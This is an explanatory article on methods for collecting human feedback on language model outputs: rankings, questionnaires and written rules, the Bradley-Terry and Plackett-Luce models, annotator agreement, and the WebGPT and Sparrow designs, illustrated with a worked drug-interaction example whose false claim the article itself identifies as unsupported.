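# Ranking, questions and rules: three ways to collect human feedback on language model outputs

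## How human judgements of model outputs are collected and used

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, such as a question or an instruction. To collect human feedback, developers pay or ask people, known as annotators, to judge the model's outputs. They then use these judgements to train the model towards text that people find helpful, accurate and safe. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators can choose between outputs or rank them, answer set questions about an output, or check an output against written rules. The choice of method affects how much the developer learns from each judgement, which errors enter the data and what the work costs.

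### Why training needs human judgement

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls this objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Web text also contains plenty of errors and prejudice, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce some of both.

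Software can score some outputs without an annotator. A program can run generated code against tests or compare a sum with the known result, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list training on such "verifiable rewards" among the field's recent extensions. Advice, explanations and summaries are harder to score automatically. The older metrics for such text mostly count words shared with a reference answer, and Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, note that these scores often fail to track quality as people perceive it, particularly once developers optimise a model for them. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a worried patient, but people can often recognise one when they see it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing in mental health, traces the use of human feedback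 to that observation.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the model produces during training, and there are far more outputs than annotators can read. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that training would also have to wait for each human score, and that people find it hard to assign numbers consistently. So developers usually collect a limited set of judgements and train a second model to imitate them.

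### From prompts to a trained model

The InstructGPT paper is old by now, but it documents the steps unusually fully. The researchers took most of their prompts from people trying out earlier versions of the models, and had annotators write others. The annotators were about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on these contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts, so that the later steps began from a model that already gave passable replies.

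A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield many different outputs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues then had an annotator rank four to nine outputs from best to worst. Other projects recruit annotators from similar places. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that almost all of those on large language models used crowdworkers. In at least 13, the authors did some of the annotation themselves. Authors who don't judge outputs still influence the results through the guidelines they write.

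The rankings were then used to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to give any new output for a prompt a single numerical score. Developers typically start with a language model, replace the final layer that picks tokens with one that produces a score, and train the whole model to score the outputs annotators preferred above the ones they passed over. The training objective uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into a probability of being chosen. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest model it helped to train had 175 billion. In a test that split the annotators into groups, such reward models predicted the choices of annotators from their training data 72.4% of the time and those of unseen annotators 69.6% of the time.

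In the last step the language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The quantity it maximises is, in simplified form,

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability of that output under the model in training, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises text that the starting model would have been very unlikely to write, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is only a stand-in for the annotators. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls it an imperfect proxy that is least reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and training a language model to raise its score can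 lead it to produce such outputs.

The procedure worked well enough that later work in the field followed it. Annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3.

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, by generating several outputs to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, which is called "best-of-N" selection. This can improve the answers users receive without changing the model, or it can supply training data. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning a model on its own best outputs as a common preparation for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, another popular shortcut, trains the language model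 directly on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model. All these methods use the same data. According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, most large-scale pipelines still rely mainly on choices between two outputs.

### One medical question under three methods

Suppose a user writes: "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" The model produces two outputs. The short answer is two sentences long. It warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, can harm the kidneys, and it advises the user to ask a pharmacist before taking it. The long answer gives the same warning and advice, but adds three paragraphs on how the two drugs act and a confident assurance that taking the ibuprofen with food removes the risk. No evidence supports that assurance,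 since people take ibuprofen with food to protect the stomach, not the kidneys or blood pressure.

| Method | What the annotator sees | A possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The user's question, both answers side by side, and three buttons: first, second, equal | Long answer preferred |
| Questions | The user's question, one answer, and a form. Does evidence support the medical claims (all, some, none)? Is the answer easy to follow (yes, no)? How good is it overall (1 to 7)? | Long answer: some, yes, 5. Short answer: all, yes, 5 |
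| Rules | The user's question, one answer, and a list. An answer must not present an unsupported medical claim as fact. An answer about combining medicines must send the user to a pharmacist or doctor. | Long answer: breaks the rule on claims, meets the rule on referral. Short answer: meets both |

An annotator who values thoroughness, or who misses the sentence about food, will probably pick the long answer, while one who catches it may well pick the short one. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) formalises a comparison as the prompt, the two outputs and one of three labels, and a rating as the prompt, one output and a number, so neither records the annotator's reason. The form and the list of rules do expose the fault, provided that their author thought to ask about unsupported claims and the annotator knows enough pharmacology to answer. An annotator who has always heard "take it with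 food" may miss the fault and tick "all".

The training signal differs too. The comparison trains a reward model to score the long answer above the short one, even though the long answer contains an unsupported claim. A developer can use answers to questions, or verdicts on rules, to train a separate reward model for each criterion and then combine their scores, for instance as a weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues point out that the developer can then be strict about harm and more relaxed about helpfulness.

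### The source of the three-way division, and its blurred borders

The division into ranking-based, question-based and rule-based approaches comes from the section on collecting human feedback in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, who kept it in their March 2026 revision. Their main example of the question-based approach is WebGPT, a system that OpenAI built in 2021 to answer questions from web pages. Their main example of the rule-based approach is Sparrow, a dialogue model that DeepMind presented in 2022.

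Other surveys classify feedback differently and rarely give rules a separate class. Fernandes and colleagues sort feedback by format into numbers, rankings, natural language and everything else. *RLHF Deciphered* uses nearly the same classes, counts a yes/no answer as a rating, and puts Sparrow's mixture of rule verdicts and comparisons under "miscellaneous". *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* divides feedback into ordinal (which output is better), cardinal (how good an output is) and linguistic (comments, edits and rewritten answers). It treats rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, as a kind of cardinal feedback because they yield several scores per output.

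Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe each kind of feedback by its position on nine dimensions rather than placing it in a single list. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does the same with six attributes adapted from an earlier version of that framework. One dimension separates judgements of a single output, which include questions and rules, from comparisons between outputs. Another is the person's intent. Metz and colleagues class ratings and comparisons as evaluative and rules as descriptive, since someone can write a rule before any output exists. But when an annotator later checks an output against the rule, that is as evaluative as any rating, so rule-based feedback involves two human contributions, often from different people.

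The three-way list matches what a developer must prepare: pairs of outputs, a questionnaire or a rulebook. However, a rule can easily be rewritten as a yes/no question. "An answer must not present an unsupported medical claim as fact" becomes "Does the answer present an unsupported medical claim as fact?", and the annotator's task hardly changes. Zhao and colleagues also leave out plain ratings, although a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality is among the most common things annotators record. Such a rating fits most naturally as the simplest kind of question: "How good is this output?"

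A workable distinction is that annotators answer a question by describing an output, and apply a rule by checking whether the output meets a requirement set in advance. InstructGPT's annotators did both. Besides ranking outputs, they rated each one's quality from 1 to 7 and gave it eleven yes/no labels. One label recorded whether the output expressed an opinion, and whether the model should express opinions can be decided after the data are collected. Another recorded whether the output satisfied a constraint in the user's instruction. That label is effectively a rule, though it can be phrased as a question, because someone had already decided, before the annotators started, that a good output satisfies the constraint.

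### Agreement between annotators

Whatever the method, two people may judge the same output differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the raw percentage of items on which two annotators give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. They cite 73% between researchers in earlier work on summaries. The reward models, with an accuracy of about 70%, matched an annotator's choice nearly as often as another annotator did.

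A raw percentage can flatter. Two annotators who toss coins between two answers will agree about half the time, and where nearly every output meets a rule, two annotators who tick "meets it" without reading will agree almost always. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its definition is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the same judgements fell on the items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and worse than chance gives a negative value. The statistic works for any number of annotators and tolerates missing judgements. For ratings it can weigh disagreements by size, so that a 5 against a 6 counts for less than a 1 against a 7.

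Correcting for chance can change an agreement figure drastically. Suppose two annotators judge 100 items and agree on 90. If the items are comparisons, and each annotator picks the first answer half the time, alpha is about 0.80. Now suppose the items are checks of a rarely broken rule. Both annotators mark 90 outputs as meeting the rule, and each reports a breach in a different five of the other ten. Raw agreement is still 90%, but alpha is about −0.05 because they never agreed on a breach. By the same arithmetic, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would correspond to an alpha of roughly 0.45, assuming no ties and an even split between the two sides. A percentage from one study therefore can't be compared directly with an alpha from another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no agreement statistics.

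### Information, bias and cost

*RLHF Deciphered* says that good feedback should be informative, consistent between annotators and easy for them to give. Comparing the methods requires slightly different measures: information, bias and cost. Information is how much a judgement reveals about the output. "Long answer preferred" doesn't tell the developer why, while a verdict on unsupported claims identifies a specific fault. Bias is error that runs in one direction, and it can exist even when annotators agree. If every annotator favours the long answer because it is long, alpha is perfect and the reward model learns to reward length. Cost covers the annotators' time, wages and necessary expertise, which for the ibuprofen question may mean a pharmacist, as well as the work of writing the questions or rules beforehand.

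## Choosing and ordering outputs

Many projects ask annotators to do more than pick the better of two outputs. Given five outputs, an annotator can pick the best one, pick the best two in order (a "top-k" choice, here with k = 2) or put all five in order. A strict ranking of five outputs has 120 possible orders, while a ranking of two has only two. Some projects also let annotators mark a tie or say that they can't decide, and some ask how much better the winner is. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives "slightly better" and "significantly better" as examples of such grades, and notes that ranking many outputs burdens annotators more than comparing two.

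### InstructGPT's ranking screens

Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of the two-screen interface in which InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. On the first screen, the annotator read one output at a time next to the user's instruction, rated it from 1 to 7 and filled in the yes/no labels. On the second, the annotator sorted the outputs into slots that ran, in the published example, from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". The researchers encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. They also told annotators to skip a prompt if the user's intention was very unclear, and generally to skip topics beyond their expertise.

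The researchers showed so many outputs at once to collect comparisons faster. An annotator who ranks nine outputs implicitly judges 36 pairs, in far less time than it would take to read each pair separately. But people can keep only a few options in mind. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite a recommendation of no more than seven, which the longest InstructGPT rankings exceeded.

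The held-out annotators, who produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the training annotators. This is slightly odd, since only the training annotators had passed the screening test, which included a ranking task with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with the researchers. To save money, the researchers had only one annotator judge most of the comparisons, so we can rarely tell from the training data whether a second person would have chosen differently.

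### The Bradley-Terry model

The formula that links a reward model's scores to annotators' choices is much older than language models: the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Give each output a positive strength s, and let its chance of winning be its share of the total:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

A neural network can produce any number, including negative ones, so developers write the strength as s = exp(r), where r is the reward model's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives

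P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and sigmoid(0) is 0.5. Two outputs with equal scores therefore each have a 50% chance of winning, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring output more likely to win without guaranteeing that it does.

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) derive the same formula from economists' models of how shoppers choose. Suppose an annotator's impression of each output is its score plus random noise, and the annotator picks the output with the higher total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve, the chance of picking A is exactly the sigmoid above.

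Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. Each comparison contributes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose the reward model currently scores the long answer to the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril at 1.2 and the short one at 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the long answer is sigmoid(1.0), or 0.73. If the annotator does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, using natural logarithms. If the annotator spots the false assurance about food and picks the short answer, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

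A surprising choice also moves the scores further. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.27 when the long answer wins and 0.73 when the short one does. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the long answer, their 73 small effects on the gap cancel the 27 larger ones in the opposite direction, and the gap settles at about 1.0.

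The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one output is than another from how often it wins. In most of InstructGPT's data, only one annotator compared each pair, so there is no win frequency to observe. Fitting the reward model to a single choice alone would widen the gap between the two outputs' scores without limit, and only its training on similar pairs limits the gap.

### Whole rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

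The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea of shared strength to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of picks: the annotator chooses the best of all K outputs, sets it aside, chooses the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. The probability of each pick is the chosen output's share of the strength that remains. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K from best to worst:

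P(ranking) = product, for i from 1 to K − 1, of exp(r(yᵢ)) / [exp(r(yᵢ)) + exp(r(yᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K))]

Suppose a third answer to the ibuprofen question never mentions blood pressure and has a score of −0.8. The chance that an annotator puts the long answer first is exp(1.2) / [exp(1.2) + exp(0.2) + exp(−0.8)], or 0.67. The chance that the annotator then puts the short answer ahead of the third is 0.73, because their scores again differ by 1.0. The ranking long, short, third therefore has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72.

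With two outputs there is only one pick, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The first factor in the product is the probability of a best-of-several choice, and the product of the first k factors is the probability of a top-k choice. A full ranking contains K − 1 picks, so with at least three outputs it is strictly more informative than any single pair from the same list, according to *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026).

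### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs, dropped the tied pairs, and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the rest instead of using Plackett-Luce. Without ties, a ranking of K outputs yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give six pairs and nine give 36.

The researchers first shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it fitted its training examples closely but predicted new choices poorly. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the reward model could train on the same text eight times in one pass. The researchers therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training batch and averaged their losses. The reward model then had to score each output only once, which took much less computation, and it predicted unseen choices much better.

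Even with batching, splitting a ranking into pairs has a statistical drawback. A loss that treats the pairs as independent gives some probability to circles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which can't occur in a ranking. In the ibuprofen example, multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 0.47, while Plackett-Luce gives 0.49.

Zhu and colleagues compared learning from whole rankings with OpenAI's shortcut of splitting them into pairs. They assumed that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. Under those assumptions, both approaches converge on the right scores as data accumulate, so the shortcut is sound. It is somewhat wasteful, though, because with large samples the estimates from whole rankings vary less. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which longer rankings reduced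 the data needed in theory, but splitting the same rankings into pairs gave better results in experiments and took less computation.

### Measured gains from choices among more than two outputs

In one of the most direct tests, Tang and Feng generated several outputs for each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had an existing reward model order them. They then used variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO) to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on pairs, on the best of five outputs or on the top two of five.

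Besides Plackett-Luce, they tried a Mallows choice model, in which only the order of the outputs matters. An annotator therefore picks the better of two outputs with the same probability whether the gap in quality is small or huge. In a longer list, the chance of picking an output falls by a constant factor with each place.

The table shows win percentages against answers from older GPT-4 models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions, and Arena-Hard has 500 technical ones. The length-controlled figure adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

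| Choice formula and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (ordinary DPO), pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, all pairs from a top-two choice | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
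| Mallows, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce family, moving from pairs to the best of five raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by about eight points. Under the Mallows model, moving from pairs to the top two of five raised it by about four. Switching to the Mallows model while still using pairs raised it by more than eight. Part of the difference in the headline comparison, 53.0 against 40.2, therefore comes from the Mallows model rather than from richer feedback.

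Most of the gain also disappears after controlling for length. The best new method scored 42.0 on the length-controlled measure, compared with 41.2 for ordinary DPO and 44.2 for SimPO, which also uses only pairs. On a second base model, Gemma-2-9B, training on the top two gave a higher raw win rate than DPO but a length-controlled win rate more than two points lower. On Mistral-7B, it beat DPO by a wide margin on both AlpacaEval measures but scored about the same on Arena-Hard.

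The clearest evidence against splitting is the row for all pairs from a top-two choice. Those pairs contain the same feedback as the Plackett-Luce row for the top two, but they did far worse on every measure. Part of the gap may come from the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw when they shuffled overlapping pairs.

Longer rankings brought no further gain. With the Mallows model, ordering the top three of five gave a win rate of 52.6 and ordering the top four gave 51.1, both within the margin of error of the result for two. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and may overburden annotators. That is plausible, but a reward model did the ordering here, so fatigue can't explain the result. The experiment tests how well the training methods use a ranking, not whether people can rank five outputs reliably enough to produce the same gain. *Comparing Few to Rank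 Many* (2024) also reports that learning took fewer rounds of feedback as each round covered more items, which again favours showing more than two if annotators can cope.

### Ties and strength

A plain choice shows only which output a person prefers, not by how much, however many outputs are compared. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, which discards information the Bradley-Terry model could use, because a tie is evidence that two scores should be close. One easy fix is to count a tie as half a win for each output, so that the loss is lowest when their scores are equal.

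Another way to handle ties is to give them their own probability. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the Davidson-Luce model, which does this for groups of any size. For two outputs, a tie has a strength equal to the square root of s(A) × s(B), multiplied by a constant that reflects how readily annotators declare ties. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and a constant of 1, the rounded probabilities are 0.51 that the long answer wins, 0.19 that the short one wins, and 0.31 that they tie. Ties become more likely as the scores get closer.

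For graded strength, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two adjustments. A developer can subtract a margin m from the gap, so that the loss becomes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

and choose a larger m when the annotator has ticked "significantly better". In the ibuprofen example, a margin of 1.0 cancels the whole gap. The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart than it would after a mild preference. Alternatively, the developer can replace the all-or-nothing label with a fraction. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75 of a win, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1, and training stops widening the gap there. Both adjustments give a single annotator's verdict some of the information that would otherwise take many annotators to reveal. They depend, however, on the developer's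 choice of numbers, and on annotators meaning roughly the same thing by "slightly".

### Two bad answers still produce a winner

Choices determine only the differences between scores, not their overall level. In the ibuprofen example, adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.0, the probability at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31. The same is true of longer lists, since *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score doesn't change Plackett-Luce probabilities. Because annotators normally compare outputs to the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next.

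Suppose both answers wrongly tell the user that ibuprofen is perfectly safe with lisinopril. An annotator who must choose will pick one, perhaps the more polite. The record will look the same as a choice between two excellent answers, so it won't show that the user should receive neither. A developer who wants the system to withhold answers below some standard can't get that standard from the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the annotators' own example answers averaged zero. That sets a reference level for the whole dataset, but it doesn't show whether the best output for a particular prompt is any good.

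An "all are poor" button would add information about absolute quality, which rankings lack. One way to model it is to add an imaginary, barely acceptable output to every list and fix its score at zero. Pressing the button counts as ranking this output above all the real ones, and not pressing it counts as ranking at least one real output higher. Training then pushes every score in a rejected list below zero and at least one score in each other list above zero. InstructGPT's first screen recorded similar information through ratings out of 7 and labels such as harmful advice, which can show that two outputs are both bad regardless of which ranks higher. But the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

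### The reason for the choice

A comparison also doesn't record the standard that the annotator applied, and in InstructGPT that standard changed between training and evaluation. When annotators ranked outputs for training, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to prefer the more truthful and harmless output in most cases. Annotators could make an exception if the other output was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medicine or law. The same ranking could therefore mean different things in the two datasets, and nobody could tell which from the ranking alone.

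Outputs that differ widely on one standard may be nearly equal on another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give an example from UltraFeedback's ratings, in which a language model scored four outputs per prompt on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. When the researchers ordered the outputs by helpfulness, the top and bottom ones had very different helpfulness scores. When they ordered them by truthfulness, the top and bottom outputs had almost the same helpfulness scores, so a reward model that had learned only helpfulness could hardly distinguish them.

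To separate the criteria, developers can ask for a ranking on each one, or record labels beside a single ranking, as InstructGPT did. An annotator can then put the long ibuprofen answer first for thoroughness and last for accuracy, instead of trading one against the other without recording it. Both methods give annotators more work, and the developer has to decide how to combine the results.

### One score for people who disagree

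The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all annotators judge outputs by the same underlying score, with some noise. If half of them choose A and half choose B, the two outputs get equal fitted scores. But an even split can arise because two groups hold firm and opposite views, or because nobody can see a difference and everyone clicks at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) analyses which of these cases can be told apart when annotators must choose one of two outputs. It also considers asking the same annotator the same question again and letting annotators abstain. Someone with a firm view will tend to repeat the choice, while someone who was guessing will often reverse it or abstain. The paper does not treat every lasting disagreement as a clash of values, or every abstention as a sign that the two outputs can't be compared.

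Even the average preference can be impossible to recover from choices alone. Suppose that 70% of annotators mildly prefer A, with a personal score gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4. The majority chooses A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins about 52% of the comparisons and gets the higher fitted score. Yet the average gap is 0.5 in favour of B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) confirms that choices from a pool of differing, anonymous annotators can't identify the average preference, and proposes also recording how long each choice takes. People tend to decide quickly when they feel strongly, and under a standard psychological model of decision-making, the choices and times together are enough to estimate the average. The proof requires all annotators to be equally cautious, which is probably not true of real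 annotators.

A more ambitious solution is to fit separate scores for each group, which Li and colleagues do with a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. Their program estimates which group each ranking probably came from, fits a scoring model to each group, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. It doesn't require group labels beforehand.

Short rankings can make it impossible to identify groups of annotators with different preferences, however much data there is. One population might have two equally large groups, one ranking four outputs A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. In another population, the two groups might rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. If annotators see only two or three outputs at a time, both populations produce the same proportions of each ranking. In both, half of the annotators prefer A to B and half prefer C to D. To find out whether these are the same people,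 a developer needs rankings of all four outputs, or at least a record of which annotator made which choice. Building on earlier work, Li and colleagues show that a mixture of k groups can be impossible to identify from rankings of 2k − 1 outputs or fewer. Pairs therefore can't reliably separate even two groups. InstructGPT's shortest rankings, with four outputs, are just long enough for two groups, and its longest are long enough for four.

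To get round this, Li and colleagues added outputs from the untrained base model to the bottom of each ranking. Reward models scored 81% of these below the original outputs. The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback rankings, using the four criteria to represent four groups. It assigned 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion, while earlier methods based on mixtures of Bradley-Terry models assigned about 27% correctly, hardly better than guessing. It also predicted the order of 75.0% of pairs correctly, against 65.5% for a version with one score for everybody. Splitting the rankings into pairs instead of using Plackett-Luce lowered the figure to 71.6%, a modest loss given that results varied by nearly three points between runs.

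These results are encouraging, but the data suited the method. The researchers selected prompts on which the criteria produced different rankings, and the "groups" were criteria applied by a language model. In a second test, with 12 simulated user profiles, the method assigned 57.1% of the comparisons correctly. Real annotators may not divide into such distinct groups. Even if they do, the developer still has to decide whose score to train on. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a developer may want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

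## Answering questions about an output

Developers can ask annotators questions about each output to learn the reasons that a comparison leaves out. They can then train a model to predict the answers, or use the questions only to make annotators look carefully before they choose. OpenAI's WebGPT mostly used them for the second purpose.

### WebGPT's seven-step comparison

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, collect quotations and write a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Most of its questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, set out the procedure that contractors followed to compare two of its answers:

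1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. A flag ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and on coherence.
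7. Weigh everything up and decide which answer is more useful overall.

The last two steps used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Annotators did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

In the ibuprofen example, an annotator would mark the claim about food as unsupported unless the long answer cited a page for it. If the answer cited a careless health blog, the annotator would have to catch the problem when rating the blog's trustworthiness. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to choose references that annotators will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

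The researchers asked annotators to use their judgement for the final verdict but gave them a rough order of priority: whether the answer contained unsupported information, whether it dealt with the core question, whether it added anything helpful, how coherent it was, and how much of it was irrelevant. An annotator who followed that order would choose the short ibuprofen answer.

### Training on the final verdict alone

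Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model only on the annotators' final verdict, not on their marks for support and relevance. They also merged "much better" with "better", so each comparison gave the reward model one of three labels: first answer, second answer or tie. Although they collected question-based feedback, WebGPT learned from comparisons, much as InstructGPT did.

Nakano and colleagues tried to use more of the data by giving the reward model an auxiliary loss, an extra training task in which it also had to predict some of the annotators' other answers. A network that has to predict whether claims are supported might learn features that also help it predict the verdict. The extra task did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the researchers still called the idea promising.

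The questions may have improved the verdicts, since the researchers designed the procedure to make comparisons less ambiguous. Annotators agreed 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed at nearly the same rate without checking individual claims, although they judged different outputs. So the agreement rate doesn't show whether the questions helped.

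Annotators could also skip most of the questions. For most of the project, they had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of tasks, and in the rest they had to give only the final verdict. Towards the end, the researchers dropped the question flags, which they thought annotators overused, and made the comparisons on unsupported information and coherence compulsory in every task.

### Sparrow's questions about plausibility and support

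DeepMind had more success with an auxiliary loss in Sparrow, its dialogue model, which could search Google and show a passage as evidence beside its reply. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe the questions that annotators answered before picking the best of several replies. Before seeing any replies, the annotator said whether the system should search the internet. For each reply with evidence, the annotator then said whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. For each reply without evidence, the questions were whether it was plausible and whether facts from the internet could support it. (Sparrow is better known for its written rules, which "Judging outputs against written rules" describes.)

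The two main questions came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered questions with exact quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) defined a plausible answer as a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. An answer counted as supported only if the evidence convinced the annotator that the whole answer was true. Annotators had to say no if they needed any further information or knew that the answer was false. The long ibuprofen answer would be plausible, but it would not be supported if its quotation covered the risk to the kidneys and left out the claim about food.

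Menick and colleagues used these answers for training in two ways. They fine-tuned their language model only on sample answers that annotators had marked as both plausible and supported. They also had the reward model predict a single yes/no label, whether an answer was both, and averaged the loss on that task with the loss on comparisons. Sparrow's reward model had a similar objective:

loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × question loss + β × (sum of scores)²

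Here α sets the share of training devoted to the questions, and the last term keeps the scores centred near zero.

Glaese and colleagues report that two auxiliary losses improved preference modelling: this question loss and one that used an "all are poor" button of the kind described in "Choosing and ordering outputs". Their description of the reward models doesn't give the size of the gain or each loss's contribution to it.

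A "supported" label also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because the source can be wrong, and no training method can remove this limitation. On a set of short factual questions, annotators judged 80% of the answers from GopherCite's best configuration plausible and supported, but Menick and colleagues found no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If a web page claims that food makes ibuprofen safe with lisinopril, an annotator who trusts the page will mark the long answer as supported.

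### Possible reasons for the different results

The explanations below are conjecture based on differences between the two designs. The most obvious difference is missing data. Sparrow's annotators answered the questions about every reply, while WebGPT's could usually skip them. Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. If annotators had answered the extra questions only when required, about 1,600 of those comparisons would have had a full set of answers. The true number was probably higher, since some annotators will have filled in optional parts.

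The extra task was also simpler in Sparrow. Its reward model predicted one yes/no label for a whole reply, whereas WebGPT's annotations covered individual claims, references and several comparisons. The label may also have been more useful to Sparrow. WebGPT's answers all came with references, but Sparrow's annotators often chose between replies with and without evidence, so its reward model had to learn when a quotation improved a reply. A label for whether the quotation supports the reply is directly relevant to that.

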